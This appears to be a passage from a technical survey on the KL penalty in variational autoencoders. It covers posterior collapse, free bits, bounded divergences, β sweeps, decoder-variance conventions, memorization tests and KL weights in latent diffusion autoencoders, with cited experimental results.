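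Another repair is to number the nodes by a fixed rule, but the model may not follow the rule when it generates. *Order Matters* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested a model called GraphGEN and found that only 9.1% of its generated graphs came out in the order its training assumed. GraphGEN therefore overestimates the negative log-likelihood of its own samples by at least ln(1/0.091) = 2.4 nats on average. *Efficient Graph Generation with Graph Recurrent Attention Networks* (2019) adds up the probabilities for a handful of orders. With five orders, the sum improves on the best single order by at most ln 5 = 1.6 nats.

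Chen, Han and colleagues instead treat the order as a latent code with its own encoder, which learns which orders are likely for a given graph. This gives a proper likelihood bound, but it requires another network and sampled orders, because summing over all n! orders is infeasible. *Autoregressive Diffusion Model for Graph Generation* (2023) also learns the order and has a KL term for it. *FLAGG* (2026) still lists node ordering among the main criticisms of models that build graphs step by step.

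### Priors fitted to the codes

A prior that assigns higher probability to common codes lowers the KL, and most current generators learn one. Models of images, sound and video usually fit the prior after extracting the codes, according to *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025). *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* trains the prior jointly with the encoder. Both approaches give a valid lower bound on the log-likelihood, because the ELBO holds for any prior. A PAC-Bayes bound, however, requires a prior that doesn't depend on the examples used to compute the bound.

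If each image is encoded as 50 codes from a codebook of 512 vectors, the KL to a uniform prior is 50 × ln 512 = 312 nats per image. Suppose the prior is instead a sequence model that has stored the code sequences of all 60,000 training images and gives each the same probability. The KL on the training set drops to ln 60,000 = 11.0 nats, but the KL on a new sequence is infinite. Mixing in 1% of the uniform prior makes the KL on a new sequence finite, but at 317 nats it is higher than under the uniform prior alone.

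The remedy is to fit the prior on the codes of some images and compute the KL and the bound on others. Ideally, the encoder hasn't trained on either set, since its codes for images it trained on may be unusual. This leaves less data for training, and the prior becomes outdated if the encoder changes afterward. Even with a perfect prior, the average KL still equals the mutual information between images and codes, which usually exceeds 2 nats for a useful code.

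The prior can also be fitted to the same images. If it is chosen from a list of k priors written down in advance, the bound holds with ln k added once to the sum of the KLs. A mixture with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits adds 22,000 nats, or 0.37 per image for 60,000 images. A sequence model with 10 million parameters adds about 3,700 per image. For the prior that stores the training set, the list must contain a prior for every possible set of 60,000 sequences, which adds 302 nats per image. Picking a sequence from the stored set adds another 11, for a total of 313, so memorizing the codes gives no improvement over the uniform prior.

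### Decoders that don't need the code

*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) describes a VAE with one Gaussian code per sentence. The decoder predicts each word from the code and the preceding words. In nearly all training runs, the KL penalty fell to zero. Early in training, the code is mostly noise and the preceding words are much more useful, so the decoder learns to ignore the code. The encoder then gets almost no signal from the reconstruction loss, and the penalty pulls its output to the prior.

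When the KL is zero, the KL term of a bound vanishes. But everything the model has learned is then in the decoder's weights, and the decoder can still memorize its training set.

Bowman and colleagues used two fixes. *KL annealing* starts training with β = 0 and gradually raises it to 1. *Word dropout* weakens the decoder by hiding some or all of the preceding words. The table shows their results on Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences, in nats per sentence. The VAE losses are upper bounds and include the KL.

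| Model | Training loss | Test loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees preceding words, no code | 100 | 100 | – |
| Sees preceding words, VAE | 98 | 101 | 2 |
| Sees no words, no code | 135 | 135 | – |
| Sees no words, VAE | 120 | 125 | 15 |

The code became useful when all the words were hidden from the decoder, lowering the test loss by 10 nats. But the test loss was still 24 nats higher than for the VAE that sees the preceding words, because the decoder was weaker. The generalization gap was zero without a code, 3 nats at a KL of 2 and 5 nats at a KL of 15. This fits the idea that information in the code allows some overfitting, but the decoders differ too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

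*Implicit Deep Latent Variable Models for Text Generation* (2019) lists later repairs, including repeated annealing cycles, convolutional decoders and several encoder updates for each decoder update. However, according to *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), repeated annealing made the training of Optimus, a large text VAE, unstable. That work switches to a VQ-VAE, whose KL is constant.

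*Free bits* lets each dimension of the code use a set amount of KL without extra penalty. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (Karlov and Kravatskiy, 2026) trained a text VAE on 6,000 Penn Treebank sentences with β = 0.01, then continued training from that same model in three ways. It estimated the mutual information on 256 sentences and measured how much the predicted words changed when the decoder received the code of a different sentence.

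| Penalty | Mutual information (nats) | Effect of swapping codes (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01 | 5.545 | 2.087 |
| β = 1 | 0.327 | 0.021 |
| β = 1, with 0.5 free nats per dimension | 3.934 | 0.599 |

The first value is ln 256, the largest the estimate can be with 256 sentences, so the true value may be higher. The reconstruction loss fell in all three cases, including the one where the decoder had almost stopped using the code.

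Too large an allowance causes the opposite failure. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) adds a discrete code for every token of a language model, with a uniform prior over 65,536 values, and penalizes only the part of each token's KL above a threshold. To see what information the codes store, Fleuret trained a small model on 64-character lines with scattered exclamation marks and a block of eight identical letters at a random position.

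| Free bits per character | Total for 64 characters | What the code came to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 1 | almost nothing |
| 1/8 | 8 | the position of the block |
| 1 | 64 | the position and the exclamation marks |
| 8 | 512 | the whole line |

These results match the amount of information in each line. Specifying one of the 57 possible positions takes 5.8 bits, and specifying the exclamation marks takes about 22 bits. With 512 free bits, the encoder could copy the line into the code. The decoder then had nothing to learn, and its samples from the prior were wrong.

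The same thing happened in language models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. An allowance of 2 bits per token worked, but at 4 bits the training loss and benchmark performance both collapsed. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model needs about 2.6 bits to encode a token, so 4 free bits are enough to encode the text itself. Fleuret's loss leaves out the KL below the threshold, so it is no longer an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. With an allowance of half a bit per token, the loss can leave out up to 347 nats of KL for a text of 1,000 tokens.

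With that half-bit allowance, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored 62.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 59.2% for the same model without codes. This result is a reason to add codes to a language model, but it doesn't show what the KL penalty contributed.

### A penalty with a ceiling

Instead of exempting part of the KL, one can replace it with a divergence that has a maximum. da Costa, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Graph Variational Autoencoders*, do this for a model that gives every node of a graph a 16-dimensional Gaussian code and predicts from two nodes' codes whether an edge connects them. They use two families of divergences, each with an order a. For a below 1,

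Rényi = −ln(∫ q(z|x)^a p(z)^(1−a) dz) / (1 − a)

Tsallis = (1 − e^(−(1−a) · Rényi)) / (1 − a)

Both approach the KL as a approaches 1. The Rényi divergence has no maximum, but the Tsallis divergence can't exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 2 for a = ½. For codes with μ = ±1 and σ = 0.1 in each dimension, the values at a = ½ are:

| Code dimensions | KL | Rényi | Tsallis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | 2.11 | 1.31 |
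| 10 | 23.1 | 21.1 | 1.9999 |
| 20 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 2.0000 |

Near its maximum, the penalty barely changes when the code changes. With ten dimensions, its gradient is about 39,000 times smaller than that of the Rényi divergence, so it can't pull the codes back to the prior.

Da Costa and colleagues trained models on ten graphs with five random seeds each, and varied the penalty weight from 1 to 10,000 (divided by the number of nodes). Whichever penalty they used, they measured the KL of the trained codes. They also hid 10% of the edges and measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a hidden edge above a pair of unconnected nodes. The table shows results at a weight of 100. The first graph is synthetic, with 300 nodes in planted groups, and Cora and PubMed are citation networks.

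| Penalty | KL per node, planted groups | KL per node, Cora | KL per node, PubMed | Mean AUC, six larger real graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.63 | 10.13 | 17.59 | 0.776 |
| Rényi, a = 0.5 | 2.48 | 10.79 | 17.88 | 0.777 |
| Tsallis, a = 0.5 | 55.50 | 112.99 | 48.46 | 0.779 |
| Tsallis, a = 0.95 | 1.92 | 15.16 | 27.80 | 0.775 |
| Tsallis, a = 1.5 (no ceiling) | 0.60 | 2.65 | 4.51 | 0.755 |

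The Rényi penalty of the same order behaved almost like the KL on the real graphs, which is good evidence that the ceiling causes the difference. But an elevenfold increase in the KL on Cora changed the AUC by only 0.005, and a test over all ten graphs found no significant difference between the penalties. These results give little support to the idea that a smaller KL improves predictions on unseen edges. The experiment doesn't report training AUC, so we can't tell whether the gap between training and test AUC changed.

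Most of the KL of the trained codes, which the paper calls "retained information", can be mismatch with the prior. With 300 nodes, a code can carry at most ln 300 = 5.7 nats about which node it belongs to, so at least 49.8 of the 55.5 nats on the planted-groups graph are mismatch. On a purely random graph, the Tsallis codes had a KL of 59.4 nats and predicted edges no better than chance.

Some of the extra information helped predict the topics of papers in CiteSeer, another citation network. A simple classifier given each paper's code scored an F1 of 0.427 with the Tsallis penalty and 0.327 with the KL, where 1 is perfect. The penalties scored the same on PubMed, and the KL did better on the planted groups at a low weight. The ceiling only delays collapse, because training starts close to the prior, where the Tsallis penalty acts like the KL. At the highest weight, all the penalties left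 less than 1 nat per node on nine of the ten graphs.

A bounded penalty can't replace the KL in a PAC-Bayes bound. For a network chosen from a list of M candidates, the KL is ln M, but the bounded penalty is at most 2 nats however long the list is. A bound using that penalty would fail, because a long enough list contains a network that has memorized the training labels. Converting the Tsallis value back into the Rényi divergence doesn't help, because for orders below 1 the Rényi divergence is never larger than the KL and can be much smaller. It can even be finite when the encoder produces codes outside the prior's support.

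The Tsallis divergence still gives a weaker guarantee. If its value at a = ½ is t, the probability the encoder gives any set of codes exceeds the prior's by at most √(1 − (1 − t/2)²). This limit is 0.31 for t = 0.1, but it approaches 1 as t nears its ceiling of 2, where it rules nothing out. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula, so more data doesn't improve it. A PAC-Bayes bound for the Cora model would have to use the model's KL of 113 nats, and the ceiling allowed the KL to grow that large. The nodes of a single graph also aren't independent examples, so the theorem by Mbacke and colleagues wouldn't apply even with the KL penalty.

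### Codes in layers

A hierarchical VAE stacks its codes. With two layers, the encoder draws a top code z₂ and then a lower code z₁ that depends on it. By the chain rule, the rate is the average over inputs and codes of

KL(q(z₂|x) ‖ p(z₂)) + KL(q(z₁|x, z₂) ‖ p(z₁|z₂))

Usually only the top prior is fixed. A network computes the lower prior p(z₁|z₂) and is trained on the same images as the rest of the model. The lower KL therefore measures how well this network predicts z₁, not how much information z₁ carries about the image. Suppose the top code identifies one of 60,000 training images, which takes 11.0 nats, and the lower prior has stored a detailed z₁ for each of them. The lower KL is then zero on the training set, and the layers together have memorized the detailed codes with a total KL of 11.0 nats per image, as a sequence model that stores them would. VaME avoids this by using a standard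 Gaussian prior at each of its eight steps, but its KL then repeatedly counts whatever information the steps have in common.

The top layer can also collapse. The lower code and the decoder together act as one strong decoder for the top code. If they can model the data on their own, the top KL falls to zero and the lower layer encodes all the information. The bound by Mbacke and colleagues depends only on the total rate, so it doesn't distinguish between 25 nats split as 0 in the top layer and 25 in the lower, and 25 nats split as 5 and 20.

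The bound can omit the lower KL if z₁ is drawn from its prior instead of from the encoder, provided that the lower prior and the decoder were trained on other images. For a split of 5 + 20 nats on images in the MNIST format, this reduces the part of the bound that doesn't shrink with more data from 99 to 44, which is still above the largest possible error of 28. The reconstruction loss must then also use the z₁ drawn from the prior, so the reconstructions lose any detail the encoder had put into the lower layer.

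## Testing whether the penalty helps, and setting its weight

We can't tell from the available bounds whether the penalty helps a particular model, so the practical alternative is to train the model with several values of β and compare the results on unseen data. In the largest published comparison of this kind, a smaller β usually gave better reconstructions of new images. In a theoretical analysis of a much simpler VAE, the best β depended on the noise in the data and the size of the training set. Most current image autoencoders use a tiny β, for reasons mostly unrelated to overfitting.

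### A test procedure

1. Decide which kind of generalization matters. For reconstruction, measure the distortion on unseen data. For likelihood, use the test value of D + R, with a weight of 1 on R whatever β was in training. For sampling, compare generated images with held-out ones, for example by FID.
2. Write down the decoder variance and whether the code sums or averages the two loss terms. Without this, the value of β means nothing to anyone else.
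3. Train with about a dozen values of β, spaced over several orders of magnitude and including 0, with several random seeds for each.
4. Record the rate and the distortion separately, on training data and on test data, and plot one against the other. This gives two rate-distortion curves, with one point per β.
5. Repeat with a smaller training set and with a shallower or deeper network.
6. Split the rate into mutual information and mismatch with the prior. The simplest estimate of the aggregate distribution averages the encoder distributions of one batch. With 512 images, this can't give a mutual information above ln 512 = 6.2 nats, so a flat curve at that value says nothing about the model.
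7. Choose β on a validation set and report the result on a third set.

Testing twelve values of β with two depths, two training-set sizes and five seeds means training 240 models, which is practical only for small networks. For a large network, testing three or four values of β is still far better than testing just one.

Training distortion should rise with β, because a larger penalty puts less relative weight on reconstruction. If the penalty prevents overfitting, test distortion should fall to a minimum at some positive β and then rise. If test distortion rises from the start, the penalty only makes reconstruction less accurate, even if the gap between training and test distortion narrows.

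### Six thousand VAEs

Bozkurt and colleagues ran this test on more than 6,000 VAEs. To make memorization easy to see, they generated 163,840 color images of a J-shaped tetromino (a Tetris piece) that varies in rotation, color, size, and horizontal and vertical position. An existing dataset of simple shapes was unsuitable because its shapes are nearly convex, so rotating one changes few pixels and a stored image can pass for a correct reconstruction.

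They divided the images in four ways:

- *Random half:* about 82,000 images for training and as many for testing, so that most test images have a close neighbor in the training set.
- *Checkerboard:* the same numbers, but the test set contains combinations of features that never occur in training. Each single feature value does occur.
- *Constant volume:* between 8,000 and 65,000 training images drawn from the full range of features, so that a smaller set is also sparser.
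- *Constant density:* equally small training sets from a narrower range of features, so that neighbors stay equally close.

The main experiments used fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units, ten-dimensional codes, and 12 values of β from 0.001 to 5.

With the random half, there was almost no generalization gap, and three layers did better than one. With the sparse set of 16,384 training images, the one-layer network's test distortion was U-shaped in β, as the overfitting explanation predicts. Stopping training early removed the rise at small β, which supports the view that these models had overfitted.

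In the three-layer network, by contrast, some reconstructions resembled stored training images at large β, but this was not apparent at small β. The difference between test and training distortion grew with β, whereas in the one-layer network it shrank. The test value of the likelihood bound and the estimated likelihood were both best at β = 0.1, where the three-layer network did almost as well as the one-layer network.

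β = 0.1 isn't a general optimum, however. On the random half and on the dense small sets, the likelihood was best at or near β = 1, as one would expect from an objective that bounds it.

The number of training images mattered less than their density. At constant density, the three-layer curves for 8,000 to 56,000 images were almost indistinguishable. Extra passes through the smaller sets did not cause the memorization. Every model trained for 257,000 steps of 128 images, which is about 400 passes through the random half but 2,000 through a set of 16,384, yet the dense set of that size did not show the same memorization. The checkerboard results resembled those for the sparse set, and in both cases test images lie about equally far from their nearest training images.

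Three-layer convolutional networks also reconstructed better as β fell. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys), one-layer networks mostly had a U-shaped curve, while three-layer networks came closer to improving steadily. On 3dShapes, a set of rendered scenes, however, the deeper network had the more pronounced minimum.

### Why a smaller weight helped

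Bozkurt and colleagues attribute the worse test performance at β = 1 to the mismatch term, because the models did better when they were allowed to match the prior less closely. When they lowered β below 1, the mutual information was already at its ceiling and only the mismatch still grew, and test performance kept improving until β = 0.1.

A plausible mechanism is that a single round Gaussian forces codes for very different images to lie side by side, so the decoder must change abruptly between them. This is consistent with the increase in the average size of the decoder's weights as β increased. It is also consistent with Kumar and Poole's formula, in which pulling the codes toward the origin competes with keeping the decoder smooth.

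The paper tests this reading by training models with only one of the two parts in the loss. Penalizing the mismatch alone gave nearly the same rate-distortion curve as the full penalty, while penalizing the mutual information alone gave a very different one. This is good evidence that the mismatch term shapes the curve, but weaker evidence about the mutual information. The mutual information weights ranged from 6 to 20 and the mismatch weights from 0.001 to 5, so the two experiments hardly overlap.

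The paper notes that its networks are small, its data are simple, and every model has a standard Gaussian prior. The likelihood treats each color value as the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With a Gaussian decoder, the one-layer results looked the same, but the three-layer networks often collapsed, so the most surprising finding remains untested with the most common kind of decoder.

Later work supports parts of the result. *Variational Encoder-Decoders for Learning Latent Representations of Physical Systems* (2024) compared β = 0, 0.01 and 0.1 for codes of 50 to 200 dimensions. With a second regularizer, β = 0 gave the lowest test error at every code size, though the paper treats 0.01 as the better compromise between low error and low KL. *The Implicit Delta Method* (2022) cites earlier studies in which reducing the KL weight significantly improved accuracy on held-out data. Neither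 paper repeats the comparison of depths and densities, the most informative part of the tetromino results.

### A VAE simple enough to solve

The best case for a larger β comes from theory. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) analyzes a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder, a one-dimensional code, and a decoder variance of 1. Each data point is a signal of strength ρ along one unknown direction, plus noise of strength η in every direction. The error measures how far the decoder's output is from the true signal when both are generated from the same random code, so it measures generalization in the sampling sense.

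The error depends on the ratio of training examples n to data dimensions d. When β is small, the error peaks at n = d, where the model fits the noise. For images of 784 pixels, the peak would be at 784 examples. Ordinary regression has the same peak. A larger β smooths away the model's peak, as a conventional regularizer would.

When β is large, the error instead plateaus as the dataset grows, and the plateau gets longer as β increases. A somewhat stronger penalty helps when there is little data. For ρ = η = 1, the best of the weights they compared was 1.5 when n/d was between 1 and about 2.6, and 1 when there was more data.

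With unlimited data, their formulas simplify to

R = ½ ln((ρ + η)/β)

error = (√ρ − √(ρ + η − β))²

as long as β is below ρ + η. For ρ = η = 1 this gives:

| β | Rate (nats) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.65 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 1.9 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 1 |

The error is zero at β = η. At β = ρ + η and above, the code collapses and loses the whole signal, however much data there is. Too small a weight is much less harmful, since it raises the error by at most 0.17 here.

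Both special values make sense if we read β as the decoder variance. At β = η, the decoder variance equals the noise variance in the data. At β = ρ + η, it equals the total variance along the signal direction, so noise alone can account for all the variation there and no code is needed.

The derivation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but simulations with 5,000 dimensions closely matched its predictions. Ichikawa and Hukushima also trained nonlinear VAEs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and measured FID. As the theory predicts, the samples deteriorated beyond a threshold, and the best β fell toward an estimate of the noise strength as the training set grew. A related analysis, *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023), finds that at small β the error falls and then rises again during training, so early stopping helps, much as it did for the one-layer networks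 on tetrominoes.

These results conflict with the tetromino experiments less than they appear to. Shallow networks with sparse data behave like the linear model at small β. The linear model has no equivalent of a deep network storing images at large β, because it can't memorize its training set in the limit the theory considers. Also, one study measures samples and the other measures reconstructions.

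### What β = 1 means

Kumar and Poole pointed out that changing β is equivalent to changing the variance of a Gaussian decoder if that variance is constant. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (Kim and Lee, 2024) shows that weight β with variance C produces the same gradients, up to a constant factor, as weight 1 with variance βC. For example, training with β = 10 and a variance of 0.01 is equivalent to training with β = 1 and a variance of 0.1.

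Many programs never mention a variance and just add the squared error to the KL. The Gaussian log-density divides the squared error by twice the variance, so summing the squared errors implies a variance of ½. If the program *averages* the squared error over P pixel values instead, the implied variance is βP/2. For pixels between 0 and 1, this gives:

| Squared error | Pixel values | β | Implied standard deviation per pixel |
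|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | any number | 1 | 0.71 |
| Averaged | 784 | 1 | 19.8 |
| Averaged | 196,608 (256 × 256, color) | 1 | 314 |
| Averaged | 196,608 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.31 |

With a standard deviation of 19.8 for a pixel between 0 and 1, the decoder treats almost everything as noise, and the latent code will collapse. Someone who sees this may well conclude that β = 1 is too strong in general. Averaging the KL over the latent dimensions has the opposite effect and weakens the penalty.

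Reported likelihoods have the same ambiguity. If a network reconstructs a 784-pixel image with a typical error of 0.1 per pixel, the negative log-likelihood of that same reconstruction is 457 nats with an assumed variance of ½ and −693 nats with an assumed variance of 0.01. Kim and Lee note that papers with visually similar results report log-likelihoods anywhere from minus a million to a million.

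The variance that maximizes the likelihood is the average squared error, which is 0.01 in this example. With that variance, β = 1 has its original meaning as the weight in a likelihood bound. The equivalent setting is β = 0.02 for a summed squared error and about 0.000026 for an averaged one, so a weight that looks tiny may give the standard VAE.

Kim and Lee recommend letting the variance adapt in this way and setting β separately. β then trades likelihood against agreement with the prior. A learned variance can shrink toward zero and make training unstable, which is one reason people keep it constant. The equivalence also doesn't apply to decoders without a variance, such as the one in the main tetromino experiments, or to losses that add perceptual terms to the squared error.

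### Testing for memorization

A small gap between training and test loss doesn't rule out that the model has memorized some of its images. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, test each image separately. Their score is

ln(probability of the image when it is in the training set) − ln(probability of the image when it is not)

Retraining without each image in turn would be far too expensive, so they do the following:

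1. Divide the data at random into ten parts, and train ten models, each on nine of the parts.
2. Repeat this with ten different divisions, which makes 100 models.
3. For each image, average its probability over the 90 models that trained on it, and separately over the 10 that did not. The score is the log of the ratio.

A score of 10 means that including the image made it 22,000 times as likely. In the earlier example of a decoder that stores 60,000 images, a stored image would score about 39,000.

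On CIFAR-10, the memorization scores of a convolutional VAE ranged from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97. Not all of the highly memorized images looked odd. On a set of celebrity photographs, more than half of the 5% with the highest scores were about as likely as ordinary images when the model had trained on them, so a search for low-likelihood images would miss them.

The MNIST experiment is the most useful for judging claims about overfitting. There was a clear generalization gap at a learning rate of 0.001 and none at 0.0001, but the highest score at the lower rate was still about 80. The digit with that score had a log-likelihood of −178 when it was left out of the training set and −97, a typical value for its class, when it was included. At the higher rate, large scores appeared before the gap did, so early stopping would not have prevented them entirely.

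A popular alternative is to show each generated image next to its nearest neighbor in the training set. Van den Burg and Williams found no strong correlation between their score and a test based on such distances. Shifting a stored image by a few pixels is enough to make a pixel comparison miss the match.

Their experiments compared learning rates, not KL weights. To test the penalty, one would compute the scores at two or more values of β on the same data, because scores from different datasets aren't comparable. If memorization is a privacy risk, one can train with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example. Unlike the KL penalty, it guarantees that no score exceeds a chosen value.

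For reconstructions, there is a cheaper check that needs only one model. With a fixed encoder and unlimited capacity, the best decoder outputs a weighted average of the training images, where image i has the weight

q(z|xᵢ) / Σⱼ q(z|xⱼ)

One can compute this average for a new image's code. If the reconstruction is closer to the average than to the new image, the decoder is probably returning stored images. Bozkurt and colleagues tried this on MNIST after removing every 9 from the training set. A network with three hidden layers turned 9s into similar digits from the training set, while a network with one layer produced passable 9s.

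### Weights in current image autoencoders

In latent diffusion, where a second model generates the codes, published KL weights from 2025 and 2026 mostly lie between 0 and about 2 × 10⁻⁵. *What Makes a Good Medical Image Tokenizer?* (Bubeck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 10⁻⁶ for its continuous autoencoder, and *What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?* (2026) uses the same weight for a generic baseline. *Exploring Representation-Aligned Latent Space for Better Generation* (2025) uses 2 × 10⁻⁵. These weights are only roughly comparable because of the differences in summing and averaging.

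*SpeeDiff* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent sweep, training the autoencoder and the diffusion model together on ImageNet. The noise column below is calculated from the average log-variance reported in the paper. PSNR measures the pixel accuracy of reconstructions (higher is better).

| KL weight | Noise σ in the code | FID of generated images | FID of reconstructions | PSNR |
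|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically 0 | 3.91 | 0.34 | 27.59 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 2.48 | 0.39 | 27.33 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 | 1.94 | 0.44 | 26.98 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.032 | 1.69 | 0.59 | 26.05 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.116 | 1.86 | 0.87 | 24.83 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.345 | 2.76 | 1.46 | 22.08 |

Reconstruction gets worse with each increase in the penalty weight, but generation improves up to a weight of 10⁻⁵ and then declines. This is solid evidence that a small penalty can help the generator, but the table doesn't compare training and test loss, so it can't show whether the penalty reduces overfitting. The penalty probably helps generation because noise in the codes prepares the decoder for the diffusion model's small errors.

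Another reason for the penalty is to control the scale of the codes. According to *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), an unregularized autoencoder can produce codes of arbitrary magnitude, which don't suit the diffusion model's noise levels. The paper uses a penalty weight of 10⁻⁶ for a code of 512 numbers and reduces it proportionally for longer codes. Larger weights made its autoencoder collapse.

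But dividing the codes by their standard deviation also fixes the scale, and several groups found they did not need the penalty. *CADCrafter* (2025), which generates computer-aided designs, tried a weight of 10⁻⁵, saw no improvement in the diffusion model, and dropped the penalty. In *REGLUE Your Latents with Global and Local Semantics for Entangled Diffusion* (2025), the autoencoder compresses the features of a pretrained vision model instead of pixels. Raising its KL weight consistently worsened the generated images, and plain squared error worked best.

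*Audio Super-Resolution with Latent Bridge Models* (2025) compared weights from 0 to 10⁻³ and got the best results at 0 and 10⁻⁷. Its generator starts from the code of a low-quality recording, not from Gaussian noise, so there is less reason to make the codes Gaussian. The codes spread out at low weights, and the paper rescales them by a constant.

In *Improving the Diffusability of Autoencoders*, Skorokhodov, Girish and colleagues (2025) describe two opposing effects of the KL penalty. It brings the codes closer to the Gaussian from which diffusion starts, but its random noise also adds fine-grained variation that the diffusion model has to learn. They replace it with a penalty that requires a shrunken code to decode to a shrunken image, which reduced FID on ImageNet by 19%.

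For a new model of this kind, it is reasonable to try KL weights of 0, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, rescale the codes each time, and choose the weight that gives the best generated images. Choosing by reconstruction quality alone would almost always lead to a weight of 0.

### Symptoms and responses

When reconstructions of new images look like training images, it is better to try a smaller β first, along with early stopping. Raising β in a deep network may make things worse, as it did with the tetrominoes. Adding training images close to the ones that fail helps, but adding them elsewhere in the data space may do little, judging by the results at constant density. Stronger compression may also help. Bubeck and colleagues found that memorization in medical image models was mild and decreased with stronger compression, although they varied the size of the code and not the KL weight.

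A dimension has collapsed, meaning that it is unused, if its KL averaged over the data is near zero. Collapse is a fault when reconstructions lack detail that the code could have stored, but in the linear model a dimension should collapse if the data vary less along it than the decoder's noise. In a β-VAE for ocean and climate data, *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* (2026) found that KL weights between 0.01 and 1 concentrated the information in fewer dimensions, and ultimately used 0.0005.

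The first thing to check is the implied decoder variance, because averaging the squared error may have made the penalty hundreds of times stronger than intended. KL annealing can help a model that collapses early in training, but neither annealing nor more data can help if the final β is above the threshold above which collapse is optimal. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (Shi, 2026) instead adds a term that rewards varied values in each latent dimension. On a dataset of simple shapes, this raised a score of how actively the dimensions encode data by 43 to 62% over a standard VAE. The best version also cut reconstruction error by 38%, but other versions did not improve it as much.

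If samples from the prior are poor, reconstructions of held-out images can help identify the cause. If the reconstructions are also blurry, the decoder variance is probably too large, and a smaller β will sharpen both. If they are sharp, the decoder works, but it wasn't trained on codes like those drawn from the prior. A larger β then brings the codes closer to the prior but loses detail. Fitting a prior or a diffusion model to the codes after training avoids this loss because it leaves the encoder and decoder unchanged.
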